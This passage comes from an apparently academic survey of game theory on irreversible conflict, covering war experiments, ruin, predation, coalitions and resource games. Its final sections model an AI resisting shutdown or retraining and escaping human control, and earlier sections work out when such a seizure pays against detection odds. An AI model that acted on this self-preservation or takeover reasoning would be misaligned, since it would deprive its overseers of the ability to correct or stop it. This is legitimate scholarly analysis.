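| Cost of fighting 1 instead of 5 | 15 | war | 71.8% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 11 | peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | 11 | war | 28.9% |
| Same two players for 20 games | 11 | war | 37.4% |

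The first four rows differ only in the value of fighting. In theory, the rate should jump from 0 to 100 per cent as that value passes 10. Subjects did respond to the value of fighting, but the rate rose steadily, from 27 per cent at a value of 7 to 41, 57 and 72 per cent at values of 9, 11 and 15.

Binding promises helped less than they should have. The rising player needed to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages, but promised less in 42 per cent of games. The declining player fought in 60 per cent of those games and in 32 per cent of the rest. Non-binding promises made no detectable difference in the basic version, as one would expect if subjects understood the commitment problem. Declining players gained from binding promises, but rising players did not earn more, because they sometimes offered more than they needed to.

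Letting players exchange messages halved the rate of fighting, although it should have had no effect. These players tended to settle on either 10 tokens in the first stage and none later or 5 tokens in each stage, both of which divide the total equally. An offer of 5 tokens in the first stage led to a fight 31 per cent of the time when players could communicate, compared with 66 per cent when they could not.

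Playing repeatedly with the same partner also reduced fighting. However, each of the 20 games began with new tokens and both players at their original strength, so a defeat lasted only until the next game. The result therefore does not show that repetition protects people from irreversible moves. In later games, a partner could be less generous to a declining player who had fought, or reward one who had held back. Pairs also got stuck in conflict, as a fight in one game made a fight in the next about 37 percentage points more likely.

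*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014) reports a similar result from a game in which players could produce goods or take them from others. With repeated interaction, some groups stopped fighting, often after much early conflict. To reach peace, players had to make themselves vulnerable and leave a defeated opponent's resources alone. This can work only if the defeated opponent is still in the game and able to respond.

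### Risk, fairness and experience

Attitudes to risk complicate all of these results, since fighting is a gamble and settling mostly is not. In McBride and Skaperdas's game at δ = 0.5, subjects choose between an expected 40 points and an even chance of losing 30 or winning an expected 140. Caution could therefore explain why many subjects settled where the theory predicts conflict, but it cannot explain why more than a quarter of choices were flips when there was no later round. Those subjects may have liked gambling or misunderstood the game. The questionnaire had no questions about attitudes to risk, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

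Fairness seems to matter as well, especially in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues. When fighting cost 9 tokens, the declining player should have accepted anything above 7. Many held out for 10, half the total, and fought if they were offered less. When they were offered 10, they fought only 8 per cent of the time. In response, rising players learned to offer 10 almost always, and fights nearly disappeared in the later games. A wish for equal shares can thus cause fights that the theory rules out, and it can also prevent fights that the theory predicts, unless fighting is cheap enough. When it cost 1 token, declining players fought 65 per cent of the time even after an offer of 10.

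In several cases, subjects with more experience behaved more as the theory predicts. In Tingley's experiment, the difference in behaviour between the two discount factors grew when subjects played the series again. Tingley also ran the game at δ = 0.7 with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely. McBride and Skaperdas found that 35 of the 52 subjects who could explain why a longer game favoured flipping had behaved as predicted, compared with 4 of the other 20. But they asked for the explanation only after the last match, and some subjects may have worked it out by then.

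This learning makes the results harder to apply outside the laboratory. Subjects could lose everything in one match and start the next on equal terms with a new partner, while a government that loses a decisive war may never get to use what it has learned. Tingley's first series may be the better guide to decisions that people face only once. In that series, the discount factor had no effect on the overall rate of rejection.

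The claim that a longer future can increase conflict rests on two experiments with 72 students each. They used different games and produced effects in the same direction, which is good evidence that the mechanism can operate in people who know the rules and the odds. They are much weaker evidence for the exact thresholds. The stakes were also small, with average earnings ranging from about $10 in Nanjing to about $30 in Los Angeles. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is not comparable to losing a war.

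Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment on power shifts. Economic integration makes both sides richer but also speeds up the rising side's growth in power, which the declining side can slow with sanctions. Dong and Huang expect war at medium levels of integration, where power shifts a lot and sanctions are weak, and peace at high levels, where the threat of sanctions is severe enough to restrain the rising side.

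None of the experiments on war described here gives subjects the choice on which the folk theorem and the models of irreversible conflict differ. Subjects would need to decide in each round whether to cooperate, cheat in a way that their partner can punish, or seize a permanent advantage. Such a game could show whether people who have built up cooperation through the threat of retaliation abandon it once one of them can permanently remove the other's ability to retaliate.

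## Moves that remove a player

A player who eliminates a partner no longer has to fear that partner's retaliation. The risk of being eliminated can also give each player a strong reason to eliminate the other first, even when neither wants a fight.

### Games of ruin

In *On Games of Survival* (1956), Milnor and Shapley study two gamblers with limited money who repeat a zero-sum game until one of them is ruined. The gamblers' choices affect the odds, whereas in the classic gambler's ruin problem chance alone decides the outcome. Rubinstein and Rosenthal studied a later version in *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (1984). In games of this kind, each player starts with a stock of capital, the payoff from each round adds to it or reduces it, and a player whose stock falls below zero leaves for good. Rubinstein and Rosenthal characterised some of the Nash equilibria for players who do not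 discount the future and who regard the other's ruin as the best outcome and their own as the worst. Such players would give up any peaceful arrangement if they were certain to ruin the other, so only the risk of their own ruin can restrain them.

Firms usually care about profit instead, so they value a rival's ruin only for the profit it brings them. In *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints* (Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, 2015), two firms choose how much to produce in each round, and a firm that makes a loss must leave the market. In one example, the firm with lower costs earns 9 a round in ordinary competition. It can produce enough to force its rival into a loss, which cuts its own profit to about 8 in that round, and then earn 12.25 a round as a monopolist. With c = 9, d = 8 and w = 12.25, it leaves the rival alone only if δ is at most 0.235, so it would attack if it valued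 the next round's profit at even a quarter of this round's.

This also weakens the usual way of sustaining a cartel, in which firms keep prices high by threatening to return to ordinary competition. Here that competition is unstable, because the stronger firm would use it to ruin the weaker one.

Beviá and colleagues recover a folk theorem when average costs rise with output. Some pairs of outputs are then safe, meaning neither firm can bankrupt the other without also bankrupting itself. Very patient firms can sustain any safe pair that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. Only safe outputs count as punishments in calculating that payoff, because a firm that floods the market to punish its rival could expose itself to bankruptcy.

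Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (2016) studies markets in which any firm can start a price war that lasts until it or its rivals go bankrupt. Financially stronger firms are more likely to survive, and each firm's strength varies randomly over time. Suppose that two very patient firms share a profit of 6 a round and that the stronger one would win a price war with probability 0.7. It can secure an average of 4.2 a round by fighting now. The weaker firm would gladly promise it that much, but their positions will eventually reverse. The firm that is now weaker will then be able to secure 4.2 by fighting, leaving at most 1.8 for its rival. The stronger firm therefore attacks while it has the advantage. The same happens in Powell's models of shifting power, but here the advantage moves back and forth at random.

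Wiseman proves that if no new firms can enter and the firms are patient enough, every Nash equilibrium has a price war that begins almost immediately and continues until at most one firm is left. The theorem requires that firms can avoid bankruptcy by colluding and that a firm's best chance of winning a war, multiplied by the monopoly profit, exceeds an equal share of the collusive profit. The second condition fails in one of Wiseman's examples, where two firms at opposite ends of a market jointly earn twice what either would earn alone, so neither would gain even from a certain victory.

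Wiseman's historical examples include a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner, and its poorer competitor collapsed. In the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, by contrast, bankruptcy did not remove a competitor, because courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business.

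Whether a firm gains from ruining a rival also depends on what follows the rival's exit. In *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry* (Rosenthal and Spady, 1989), a new firm immediately replaces any firm that fails. Ruining a rival is then not always attractive, since the newcomer may be harder to deal with. But firms close to ruin have little to lose by playing aggressively, which makes them attractive targets.

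### Quitting games

In a quitting game, play ends for everyone as soon as any player quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit. Fischer's *ε-Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2011) sets everyone's payoff at 0 if nobody ever quits. Solan and Vieille proved in 2001 that these games have near-equilibria for any number of players if the payoffs meet certain conditions.

With three players, quitting can help one of the others and hurt the third. Solan (2000), in *The Dynamics of the Nash Equilibrium Correspondence and n-Player Stochastic Games*, discusses an example by Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze:

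| Who quits | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody else is going to quit, each player should quit and take 1. But each would rather wait for one particular opponent to quit, which gives the waiting player 3. Suppose all three quit with the same small probability in every round. Quitting now is worth about 1, while never quitting is worth about 1.5, because the opponent whose exit gives the player 3 and the one whose exit gives 0 are equally likely to quit first, so everyone would wait. If only player 1 ever quits, player 3 ends up with 0 and would do better to quit first. No plan with constant quitting probabilities comes close to being an equilibrium.

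The players can take turns instead. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 does the same in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. Their expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1, and none of them gains by quitting out of turn or by staying when it is their turn. Solan makes a small change to the example so that when two players quit together, one of them gets slightly more than 1. The game then has no exact equilibrium, and near-equilibria that repeat in a cycle need longer cycles as the gain that players are willing to ignore gets smaller.

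### Cooperating under a risk of removal

The repeated games discussed earlier assume that a player who cooperates will still be there to enjoy the later rounds. Suppose instead that a cooperating player drops out with probability r after each round and gets 0 from then on. A minister may lose office, for example, or a developer may replace an AI model. Let V be the average payoff from cooperating. The player gets c now, and with probability 1 − r is in the same position again in the next round, so

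V = (1 − δ)c + δ(1 − r)V.

Solving for V gives

V = (1 − δ)c / (1 − δ(1 − r)).

If the risk r is zero, V equals c at every discount factor δ. If r is constant and positive, V falls as δ rises and approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

Now give the player an alternative, which is to try to seize 6 a round permanently. The attempt pays nothing in its first round and nothing afterwards if it fails. With a success chance of q it is worth 6δq, so it pays if q is greater than V/(6δ). For c = 3 and r = 0.05, the results are:

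| δ | V | Total value of cooperating, V/(1 − δ) | Success chance needed | Success chance needed if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.07 | 20.7 | 38% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 1.54 | 30.8 | 27% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 8.5% | 51% |

The total value of cooperation rises with δ, but it can never exceed 60 because the player lasts only 20 rounds on average. A permanent payoff of 6 a round is worth 120 at δ = 0.95 and 600 at δ = 0.99. V falls as δ rises because it measures cooperation against payoffs that last forever. At δ = 0.99, even an attempt that fails nine times out of ten is worth making.

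This result depends on success ending the risk. If the winner still dropped out with probability 0.05 after each round, the prize would shrink along with V, and the player would again need a success chance of about one half. The result also depends on the penalty for failure. A player who will probably be gone soon loses little by being removed. If failure instead brought a loss of 1 in every later round, the required chance at δ = 0.99 would rise from 8.5 to about 22 per cent.

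A player may also risk being eliminated by the other, which creates a motive to strike first. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. At δ = 0.99 the attempt is worth about 2.4, less than the 3 from safe cooperation, so a player who feels safe leaves the partner alone. If the player believes there is a 0.3 per cent chance per round that the partner will eliminate it, cooperation is worth only 2.3 and attacking becomes the better choice. At δ = 0.9 the player would tolerate a risk of up to about 4 per cent per round. The partner can reason in the same way, so a small suspicion on either side may be enough to make both attack.

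Striking first is even more attractive if it improves the odds of winning. In *Collusion under financial constraints* (Kawakami and Yoshida, 1998), whichever of two firms first undercuts the other is certain to win the resulting price war. As Wiseman describes their result, firms that are patient relative to the length of such a war cannot collude, because each would try to start it first.

### Doubt about what the other side will do

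Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, give a precise account of how much this fear matters. In each round, two groups simultaneously choose peace or attack. If both choose peace, each gets a payoff π and the game continues. Any attack ends the game, with three possible total payoffs for a group:

- F if it launches a surprise attack
- W if both attack at once
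- S if it is the victim of a surprise attack

F is larger than W, and W is larger than S. Both groups attacking is therefore always an equilibrium, since a group that expects an attack would rather get W than S. If everyone knows all the payoffs, lasting peace is also an equilibrium as long as

F ≤ π/(1 − δ),

where the right-hand side is the total value of permanent peace. The payoff of the victim doesn't appear in this condition. Groups that have settled on peace do not expect an attack, so how badly one would hurt them makes no difference.

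Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let the value of peace vary a little from round to round, and give each group a private and very accurate estimate of it. A group whose estimate is low enough will attack regardless of what it expects from the other. A group with a slightly higher estimate has to worry that the other's is low enough for an attack, so it may attack as well, and this worry spreads to still higher estimates. At the point where it stops, a group considers an attack by the other side as likely as not. When the groups are equally strong, peace there has to be better than attacking against even odds, which requires

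F + W − S < π/(1 − δ).

The fear persists even as the estimates become more accurate, and the stricter condition still applies when the errors are vanishingly small. If that condition fails, the groups fight immediately even in the most peaceful equilibrium.

Suppose two very patient groups share a pie of 6, a war permanently destroys a quarter of it, and the winner takes the rest. A surprise attack wins with probability 0.6. In average payoffs per round, peace is worth 3, a surprise attack 2.7, a simultaneous attack 2.25 and being attacked 1.8. Since 2.7 is less than 3, peace is an equilibrium if everyone knows the payoffs. But 2.7 + 2.25 − 1.8 is 3.15, more than 3, so peace cannot be sustained under strategic risk. A group would attack if it thought the other was more than 40 per cent likely to attack.

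More destructive weapons can make this worse. Suppose new weapons lower the payoff from a surprise attack to 2.6, from a simultaneous one to 2.1 and from being attacked to 1.2. A group would then attack if it thought an attack more than 31 per cent likely, because the victim now loses much more than the attacker. The usual theory of deterrence predicts a safer peace instead, because attacking a peaceful neighbour has become less attractive. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that weapons of intermediate power, such as automatic guns in a civil war, may undermine peace even though nuclear weapons can support it. If weapons are so destructive that it hardly matters who strikes first, there is little to gain from pre-emption.

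Unequal strength gives the stronger group more reason to attack a peaceful neighbour, which always makes peace harder when payoffs are known. But it also means that the stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker one has little to gain by launching one. Under strategic risk, unequal groups can therefore keep the peace when equal ones would fight, provided that the weaker group can still inflict substantial losses on an attacker.

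Fear of attack also changes the conclusion about peacekeepers who arrive late. If all payoffs are known, a promise to stop a war after some delay encourages attacks, because a shorter war is less of a deterrent. Under strategic risk, the promise also limits what a victim can lose, which reduces the need to strike first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that the promise is most likely to help when the gap between attacker and victim keeps growing during a war. When victims can retaliate effectively and the gap closes, intervention helps only if it comes early enough. This suggests that outside protection is most valuable where a first strike would bring a lasting advantage.

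The model leaves out bargaining and takes the stocks of weapons as given, so the groups can't buy each other off or disarm. In the model of *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a more aggressive opponent makes a player more cautious.

### Three or more players

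In a larger group, an accomplice may turn on the attacker once the victim is gone. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses this problem. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and any set of players with more than half of the group's total can eliminate the others. The survivors can then do the same among themselves, and nobody can make a binding promise not to. Players want above all to survive, and after that to hold as large a share of the survivors' power as possible.

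One can work out who survives by starting with the smallest groups. A single player is a stable group. Two players with unequal power are not, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. In general, a group is stable if no smaller stable group within it holds more than half of its power.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, have power of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. So A won't join B or C, and B won't join C. Since no player is stronger than the other two combined, all three survive.

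Patience can prevent these betrayals. Suppose that the players divide a pie of 6 in proportion to their power, which gives A c = 1.5 a round. If A and B eliminate C, A gets d ≈ 2.57 in that round and w = 0 a round after B turns on A. A therefore refuses to take part if δ is at least about 0.42. The other possible betrayals require less patience to prevent. C's elimination is permanent, but w is low because B, rather than C, ends A's gains.

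A fourth player, D, with power of 10 upsets this arrangement. D is stronger than any two of the others combined, but A, B and C together have 12 of the total of 22. They also form a stable group without D, so they can eliminate D and then stop. If D proposed to A and B that they eliminate C instead, they would refuse, because D would then hold 10 of the remaining 17 and could eliminate them both. If D had 13, D would hold more than half of the total and could eliminate everyone else. D's strength therefore puts D in danger unless it exceeds the combined strength of the others.

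A weak newcomer can endanger the strongest of the original three. If the newcomer, D, has a power of only 2, then A, B and D hold 9 of the total of 14, and none of them is stronger than the other two combined. They can eliminate C and remain stable. They prefer this to any other stable majority because it gives each of them the largest possible share of the remaining power.

If D again has 10 and a fifth player, E, joins with 20, all five survive. E has slightly less than half of the total of 42, so the other four could eliminate E, but A, B and C would then eliminate D. D therefore refuses to join them. E cannot find allies either, because E would be stronger than any three of the others combined. But this peace depends on all five players being present. If A died of natural causes, E would have 20 of the remaining 39 and could eliminate the rest.

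These results assume that everyone knows everyone's power, that attempts never fail, and that a victim's power disappears. If A and B could divide C's power so that each had exactly 6, neither could eliminate the other, and C would no longer be safe.

The threat of entry can give rival firms another reason not to drive each other out of business. Wiseman finds that the possibility of costly entry can make collusion easier. A potential entrant might risk a price war against one firm, but its chances of winning against several are too low to make entry worthwhile. A firm that drives out its partner may therefore have to fight the next entrant alone.

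## Permanent changes that support cooperation

An irreversible move can also leave the player who makes it worse off. A farmer who overgrazes a shared pasture until the soil washes away ruins it for everyone, including himself. Such a move lowers w, which makes cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 3 and d = 5, the threat of permanent mutual defection gives w = 1, and cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2. If a single defection instead ruined the game and left both players with 0, a δ of 0.4 would be enough.

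### Defection that makes the game poorer

*Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) studies a game with a rich state and a poor state. A player who cooperates loses 1, and the partner gains 2 in the rich state or 1.2 in the poor one. The next round takes place in the rich state if both players cooperate, and in the poor state otherwise.

Each player in a simulated population of 100 follows a simple rule, based only on the current state and the previous round, rather than working out an equilibrium. Players tend to copy rules that earn more, occasionally try a random new rule and sometimes make mistakes. With these payoffs, the population moved quickly towards full cooperation. There was little cooperation if the game always stayed in one state, whether rich or poor.

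Cooperation spreads through a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, under which a player cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Suppose both players use this rule and one defects once. The defector gains 1 by avoiding the cost of cooperating. In the next round both defect in the poor state, so the defector gets 0 instead of 1. Then both cooperate again, but still in the poor state, where each gets 0.2 instead of 1. In total the defector gains 1 and loses 1.8. In a game that always stayed in the rich state, the loss would be only 1, so the defector would break even.

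In a version with four players, each can pay 1 into a common pot. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor and divides the result equally. After a round in which everyone contributed, the factor is 1.6. Hilbe and colleagues varied how far it drops after defections:

| Effect of defection | Factor after 1, 2, 3 and 4 defections | Cooperation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
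| Gradual | 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 15% | 0.09 |

Players earned the most in the version with the lowest factors, because they seldom defected and so rarely faced them.

A changing state does not always support cooperation. With two players and two states, there are eight ways in which the number of cooperators can determine the next state. Players spent more time in the rich state in six of them but cooperated in only two, where mutual cooperation leads to the rich state and mutual defection to the poor one. Players also need to consider future payoffs. In a comparable model where they respond only to current payoffs, cooperators die out even though defection damages the environment.

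These results depend on the poor state being temporary. In another version, mutual cooperation in the poor state restores the rich one only with probability q. Cooperation was most common at an intermediate q, since defectors lose more when recovery is slow. But at q = 0, when players can never leave the poor state, cooperation did not last. A population using win-stay, lose-shift withstood an average of only 24 new rules before one took over, compared with about 930 at q = 1. Mistakes eventually trap the players in the poor state, where the benefit of cooperation is too small to sustain it.

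Recovery also affects whether knowing the current state helps players cooperate. In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, this knowledge increased cooperation when the poor state always ended after one round, but reduced it when mutual defection prolonged the poor state.

Hilbe and colleagues do not discount the future in their main simulations. When they used discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, players cooperated substantially even in a game that never changed. A changing state therefore matters most in very long games where mistakes have time to accumulate.

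Everyone also suffers equally from the poor state. Hilbe and colleagues give a counterexample that starts with the same kind of prisoner's dilemma but permanently changes the payoffs once one player defects while the other cooperates. From then on, whatever either player does, the defector receives the benefit of cooperation without paying its cost, while the other pays the cost and receives nothing. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in this game.

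### A resource that overuse destroys

Depleted resources often recover. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) distinguishes resources that renew themselves from those that recover only if their users limit their use. But a fish stock can also collapse permanently. The closest case to this in the work of Hilbe and colleagues is a game that defection may end permanently.

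Suppose that two users of a fishery get 3 each per round when both hold back, and that one who overfishes alone gets 5. Each round of overfishing destroys the stock with probability q, after which both get 0. Even if the other user never retaliates, holding back yields a total of 3/(1 − δ), while overfishing in every round yields 5/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Holding back is better if

q ≥ (2/3)(1 − δ)/δ.

The chance of destruction therefore has to be at least 7.4 per cent at δ = 0.9, but only 0.67 per cent at δ = 0.99. A patient user protects the stock without any threat from the other user. Hilbe and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for their payoffs, which explains why players who always cooperate can survive in their model, although defectors would exploit them in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

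A very fragile stock deters overfishing but makes accidental overfishing more harmful. If each user overfishes by accident once in a thousand rounds and any overfishing destroys the stock, the average payoff at δ = 0.999 falls from 3 to about 1. A 0.07 per cent chance that overfishing destroys the stock would be enough to deter deliberate overfishing at that δ, and accidents would then reduce the average payoff by almost nothing. Hilbe and colleagues likewise found that players earned most when the chance that a defection would end the game was small but positive.

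A patient user may still exhaust the stock if the other user is likely to do so anyway. Suppose any overfishing destroys the stock at once, and users who overfish in the same round get 1 each. A user who is certain that the other will overfish should do the same, because holding back would earn nothing. If the other overfishes with a fixed chance each round, even an extremely patient user should hold back only if that chance is below 50 per cent. At δ = 0.9, the limit is 46 per cent.

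A user who does not depend on the stock can also profit from exhausting it. Suppose a firm catches all the remaining fish and invests the proceeds. If the investment returns 3.6 a round, w is above c, and a sufficiently patient firm empties the fishery even without a rival. The same is true if the collapse bankrupts a competitor and leaves the firm with a more profitable market elsewhere.

### Cooperation that players cannot withdraw

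In some cases, cooperation itself is hard to reverse. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, give the example of disarmament, since complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild once a country has destroyed them. In their model, two players each choose a level of cooperation in every round and can never lower it. In one of their examples, a player's payoff per round is the partner's level minus half the square of the player's own level. Each player would prefer to stay at 0, but together they do best when both choose level 1, which gives each a payoff of 1/2.

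Because levels cannot fall, neither player can take back what they have given, but each can punish a cheating partner only by withholding future increases. The players therefore cannot go straight to level 1, since a player who did so would have no further increase to withhold if the other stayed at 0. No step can be the last, because nothing would reward a player for taking it, so cooperation has to keep growing by smaller and smaller steps.

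Let xₜ be the level of both players in round t. Raising it from the previous level costs a player (xₜ² − xₜ₋₁²)/2 in this round and every later one. The reward is the partner's next increase, which starts a round later and also lasts forever. On the best path that both players can follow together, the two are equal:

(xₜ² − xₜ₋₁²)/2 = δ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ).

At δ = 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and continue with 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, approaching 0.8 without reaching it. The first step lowers a player's own payoff by 0.08 a round, which equals the gain from the partner's next step of 0.1, discounted by one round. A higher start would require ever larger steps later, which the players could not sustain.

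The limit is below 1 because a player loses more from each further step of cooperation as the level rises. Near level x, the loss from a small step is about x per unit, while the partner's matching step is worth δ per unit. Once x reaches δ, the next step is no longer worth taking. Lockwood and Thomas prove more generally that if payoffs change smoothly, cooperation stays below the efficient level at every δ below 1.

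The loss disappears, however, as δ approaches 1. In this example, the first step is δ/2, the limit is δ, and the average payoff is δ/2, compared with 1/2 under immediate full cooperation. At δ = 0.99, the players average 0.495 a round.

The players would still do better if they could withdraw their cooperation. The threat of returning to 0 would then support level 1 from the first round whenever δ is at least 1/2. Lockwood and Thomas find that even a slight ability to reduce cooperation helps, because it makes punishment harsher, which outweighs the greater temptation to cheat. With any such ability, sufficiently patient players can reach full cooperation at once. Permanence does protect the players against a complete collapse. If they stop trusting each other after four rounds at δ = 0.8, they remain at about 0.59 instead of falling back to 0.

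The result is more abrupt when costs and benefits are proportional to the level of cooperation. Suppose each unit of cooperation costs a player 0.6 and gives the partner 1, up to some maximum. At δ = 0.9, the players reach 33, 56 and 70 per cent of the maximum in the first three rounds and approach the maximum in the long run. If δ is 0.6 or lower, they do not cooperate at all.

Small steps fail when much of the benefit comes only at completion, as with a bridge that is useless until it is finished. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a player's benefit jumps when the partner reaches full cooperation. Neither player will take the last step, so even extremely patient players average about 0.5 a round instead of 1.5. Gradual cooperation can also break down when players observe each other's steps with even an arbitrarily small amount of error, as Guéron (2015) shows in *Failure of gradualism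 under imperfect monitoring*.

### Seizures that take time

Most attempts to seize a permanent advantage need preparation, which gives the others a chance to notice. Suppose that preparation takes k rounds and that in each of them the others have an independent 0.2 chance of catching the player. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8ᵏ:

| Rounds of preparation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
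| Chance of success | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

If two players share a pie of 6 equally and a player who fails gets nothing from then on, the critical chance of success for a very patient player is 1/2. An attempt is therefore worth making if it takes three rounds but not if it takes four. Less patient players are easier to deter because they put less value on a prize they have to wait for. If the player keeps getting 3 a round while preparing, a three-round attempt is worth making only if δ is above about 0.96.

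With a detection chance of 0.05 per round, the preparation would have to last 14 rounds to deter a very patient player. This assumes that the others have a fresh chance of detecting the attempt in each round. If there is an even chance that they cannot recognise the method at all, the attempt succeeds with probability above 1/2, however long the preparation lasts.

Detection without punishment deters nobody, because a player who can try again needs on average only two or three attempts, each lasting four rounds, to succeed. With the mild punishment of 2 a round, for which the critical chance is 1/4, preparation must take at least seven rounds to deter an attempt.

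A slow attempt becomes more attractive once it is under way. After one undetected round of a four-round attempt, the chance of completing the remaining three is 0.51, up from 0.41 at the start, so a player who would not have started now has a reason to finish. A player may reach this point without intending to seize anything if the first stage of a seizure looks like ordinary activity.

Deterrence may also be temporary if attempts become faster. Suppose a seizure takes eight rounds today but new methods will eventually shorten it to three. A very patient player can cooperate until then, earning 3 a round, and attack when the odds are good enough. If the others foresee this, they may want to act first, like the declining state in Fearon's model of preventive war.

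*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong players' incentives can be in ordinary repeated games, given their patience and how precisely they observe each other. Patience can partly make up for poor monitoring in these games, but when a seizure is permanent, patience also makes it more attractive.

### States that are hard to leave

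Few positions are completely permanent. Dictators fall and monopolies lose their markets, although it may take a long time. Take again the seizure that brings 5 at once and 3.6 a round until the closed state reopens, after which both players get 1 a round. If e is the chance of reopening after each round, the closed state carries a fraction

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δe)

of the weight of all rounds after the deviation. When δ is close to 1, this is about 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of e to 1 − δ. The ratio compares two lengths of time, because the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average and the closed state would last 1/e rounds if the game never stopped.

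For very patient players, w is therefore about 1 + 2.6/(1 + r). Cooperation pays 3, so it can hold if r is at least about 0.3. The table shows the average payoff from deviating:

| Chance of reopening per round | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 3.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.38 | 2.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.55 | 2.33 | 1.24 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.63 | 1.28 | 1.03 |

A chance of 1 in 1,000 makes little difference at δ = 0.99, where the game lasts 100 rounds on average, but it is enough to support cooperation at δ = 0.999. Whether to treat a state as absorbing therefore depends on how far ahead the players look.

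This ratio also explains why the starting state matters in Pęski and Wiseman's folk theorem but not in Dutta's. Dutta keeps the chance of a change fixed as δ approaches 1, so the ratio grows without limit. Pęski and Wiseman set that chance at 1 − δ times a fixed rate, so the ratio stays constant.

The player who benefits from the closed state has a reason to prolong it. At δ = 0.99 and a reopening chance of 1 in 100, deviating is worth 2.33, so cooperation can hold. If the deviator could give up 0.2 a round to reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000, deviating would be worth 3.20 and cooperation would fail.

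Reopening also deters a seizure only if the deviator cannot repeat it. In *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2024), an established firm repeatedly faces potential new competitors. Whenever one enters, the firm either tolerates it or tries to drive it out. In one type of equilibrium, called recurrent predation, the firm responds to new entry with another attack, so competition does not last.

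## Models of conflict between people and AI systems

A few writers have applied this theory to AI systems that pursue their own goals. In their models, people can permanently shut down an AI, and the AI can permanently escape human control, so each side can end the other's ability to retaliate.

### A dilemma in which attacks are final

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law professor and a philosopher, consider AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are roughly as powerful as people. They set aside weaker systems, which people can reliably control, and far stronger ones, which could overpower people whatever the law said. For the systems in between, each side can attack the other or ignore it (people's payoff comes first):

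| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, multiplied by a thousand. People "attack" an AI by shutting it down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI "attacks" people by doing anything that stops them from pursuing their own goals.

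Under current law, people and AI systems each have reasons to attack the other. An AI is its owner's property, and a company gains by replacing a system that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals with one that shares 80 per cent. If the AI resisted, the government would probably take the company's side. But the AI still has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once it has been shut down or given different ones. The threat of legal penalties does not deter it further, because it already expects to lose everything.

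Salib and Goldstein think each side would try to disempower the other permanently, since a weakened opponent could regroup and strike back. An AI that killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down would face reprisals from many more people, so it would be safer if it could disable all of them. People who disabled an AI only temporarily would likewise have to expect it to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this conclusion is open to question if neither side could credibly threaten a devastating counterattack, because a limited attack would then carry less risk. Their argument concerns only what each side would want to do, and leaves open whether either could make its victory permanent.

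### Rights as a way to make peace pay

One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make them work, but would have to treat them better. In the example, people then get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling against people who exploit it. People make it work because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

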